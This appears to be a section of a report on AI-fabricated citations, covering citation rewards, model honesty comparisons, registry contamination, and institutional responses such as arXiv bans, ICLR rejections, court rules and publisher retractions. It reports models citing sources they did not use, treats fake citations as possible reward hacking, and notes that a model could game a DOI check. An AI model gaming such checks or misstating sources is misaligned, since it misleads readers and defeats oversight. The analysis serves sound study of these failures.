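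A model can also retrieve a source and cite it without using it. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes this in agents rewarded only for correct formatting and correct answers. The paper's alternative rewards valid citations and tests whether the model relies on them. The test replaces the cited text with unrelated text and measures whether the model becomes less confident that the text is useful. The resulting agent scored higher for correct answers than a comparison agent with the same tools on all seven main test sets, but these scores don't show how often the citations supported the answers.

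None of these rewards looks up DOIs in a public registry, and none relies on existence alone. A DOI lookup would probably also need to be combined with other checks, since a model could pass it by citing a few famous papers everywhere or by leaving DOIs out. Existence is still worth rewarding as a minimum. But once developers train on a check, they need a different one to tell whether the model has improved, such as having people read a random sample of the cited sources.

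### Comparing the honesty of models

A count of invented references is not enough to rank models by honesty. Topaz and colleagues point out that audits of published papers don't show which model wrote a reference. Tests that prompt models directly avoid this problem, but their results also depend on what each model knows, whether it can search, and how often it declines. For example, Claude Opus 4.8's low count in Topaz and colleagues' test came largely from declining, which is honest, but a ranking by invented references alone wouldn't distinguish declining from better recall.

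The measure also loses its value as models improve. Queen and Zou's results show that short literature reviews can no longer distinguish the best models from one another, though specialised subjects still might.

A third of the questions in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* are about works that don't exist. Such questions compare models more fairly, because no model can recall a correct answer. But they measure only honesty about sources, and a model that admits it can't find a paper may still make up a drug dose.

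### Keeping the registry clean

An identifier check depends on the accuracy of the database it searches. DOI registries are fairly reliable, though a DOI is not evidence of quality, and a paper written entirely by AI can have one. Google Scholar is less reliable because it creates some entries from reference lists alone. Tay notes that this is useful for genuine works that exist only in print, but it also gives invented works a searchable entry with a citation count. OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar don't appear to create such entries, though loose matching may count an invented reference as a citation of a real paper with a similar title.

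Web pages that repeat a fake reference can mislead models too. Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the invented paper with 43 citations. It replied that the paper existed and pointed to a page that only cited it. The paid version sometimes found a post exposing the fake, but its answers changed with the prompt.

Legal databases had a similar problem with *Varghese*, an invented opinion that Judge Castel attached to the 2023 sanctions ruling as an example. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Westlaw and Lexis both initially added its full text and linked the citations in it. Within days they removed the text, added warnings and displayed the opinion as an image instead. Both have since occasionally linked a fake case to the real one with the same citation, and Lexis is changing its system to prevent that.

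By June 2026 only one other court had cited *Varghese*, in a ruling that disciplined a lawyer. Registry editors who watch for contamination can therefore repair it. Open registries are harder to protect because anyone can register an invented web address or package name, and the lookup then succeeds.

### Whether institutions act on the result

Identifier checks provide oversight only if someone acts on the results, and institutions differ widely in what they do. arXiv has one of the toughest rules. In 2026 it said it may ban authors from submitting for a year if there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check AI-generated content, such as hallucinated references. After the ban, a peer-reviewed venue must accept their papers before arXiv will take them. Tay notes that Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer-science section, announced the rule in posts on X rather than on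 a formal policy page, though he also explained it to *Nature*.

The high standard of proof protects authors from false alarms. But most fake references reach arXiv undetected, so the rule depends heavily on readers reporting them.

ICLR combined a rule with systematic screening. About 1,000 manuscripts submitted to the 2026 conference contained flagged citations, and the organisers told *Nature* that they rejected every one in which they found a hallucinated reference. They wouldn't say how many they rejected, so outsiders can't tell how often a flag led to a rejection.

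In late May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court changed the state's court rules to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited", UNC Law Library reports. This requires more than checking that a case exists, since a filing can misquote a real case or give the wrong page number. But the rule relies on the filer's word, and even lawyers who have been caught citing fake cases don't always check. Masnick (2026), in *ai hallucinations*, describes lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a US campaign group, whose corrected brief contained more fake cases.

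Publishers respond differently to fabricated references in submissions. Springer Nature told *Nature* that it withdraws submissions with hallucinated references. Sage and Taylor & Francis may ask for a revision instead if the errors don't affect the conclusions, and Wiley may ask authors to clarify minor problems. Individual editors can be stricter. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 over fake references and doesn't let those authors resubmit the work.

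Action is rarer after publication. When Topaz and colleagues audited the biomedical literature, publishers had done nothing about 98.4% of the affected papers (all but about 45 of 2,810), according to Eye on Optics' *Fake citations abound in medical literature*. Some publishers may not have known about the problem before the audit, and many of the papers were recent.

Ignorance can't explain why the *DARU Journal of Pharmaceutical Sciences* left a fabricated reference uncorrected. In November 2025, the journal published a paper criticising PubPeer, a website where readers discuss published research. The paper cited a *Nature* article by Ivan Oransky, a cofounder of Retraction Watch, that Oransky never wrote. Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference* (2025) reported the fake that month and identified the journal's editor-in-chief as the paper's last author.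 PubPeer users listed five references that don't appear to exist. The journal still hadn't updated the article a year later, according to Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026).

Publishers sometimes act on fake references even when a journal's editors are involved. In May 2026 the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* published an editorial by its own editors with several fake references. The editors couldn't explain how the references got there, and Taylor & Francis retracted the piece within about six months (Retraction Watch, *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal’s editors for fake references*, 2026). *Disability Studies Quarterly* retracted a paper, and its editor also wrote to the six scholars whom the paper had falsely cited (Retraction Watch, *Above and beyond*, 2026).

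These cases suggest that who receives the result of a check matters more than the result itself. ICLR's organisers could reject a paper before anyone relied on it, whereas a journal that corrects a published article has to admit its own mistake.

### Where to put the check

| Place | Who handles a failed lookup | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the model's tools | Software, which has the model try again | Stops the fake before anyone reads it | Depends on the developer, and makes later lookups less informative |
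| Before submission | The author | The author can quickly settle a false alarm | Careless authors are the least likely to run it |
| At the editor, reviewer or court | Someone with the power to reject | Doesn't rely on the author's word | Most references are genuine, so false alarms pile up |
| After publication | Readers, then the publisher | Anyone can do it | Others may already have cited the fake, and the publisher may not act |

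The check works best as a filter inside the model's tools or on the author's computer, where a false alarm wastes only a few seconds or minutes. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a link checker, the models removed nearly all their failed links. Authors can't be relied on to check their own references. Tay cites a survey of 97 researchers in which 41.5% said they copied reference entries without checking them.

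Editors therefore still need their own check, but the evidence on how well they catch invented references is mixed. Joe Shockman, the chief executive of Grounded AI, told *Nature* that the company's tool flags about ten times as many problem citations in submissions as in published work, which suggests that publishers catch most of them. However, Zhao and colleagues found that most invented references in biology preprints survived into the published versions. Both could be true, because Zhao and colleagues followed only preprints that journals later published, which excludes papers that editors rejected. Shockman's company also sells the screening, and its figure compares flagged citations, not confirmed fakes.

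The Lancet team recommends that publishers verify references when authors submit a manuscript, and that indexing services show whether anyone has checked a paper's reference list. This would help readers most if the services also showed which check the publisher had run.
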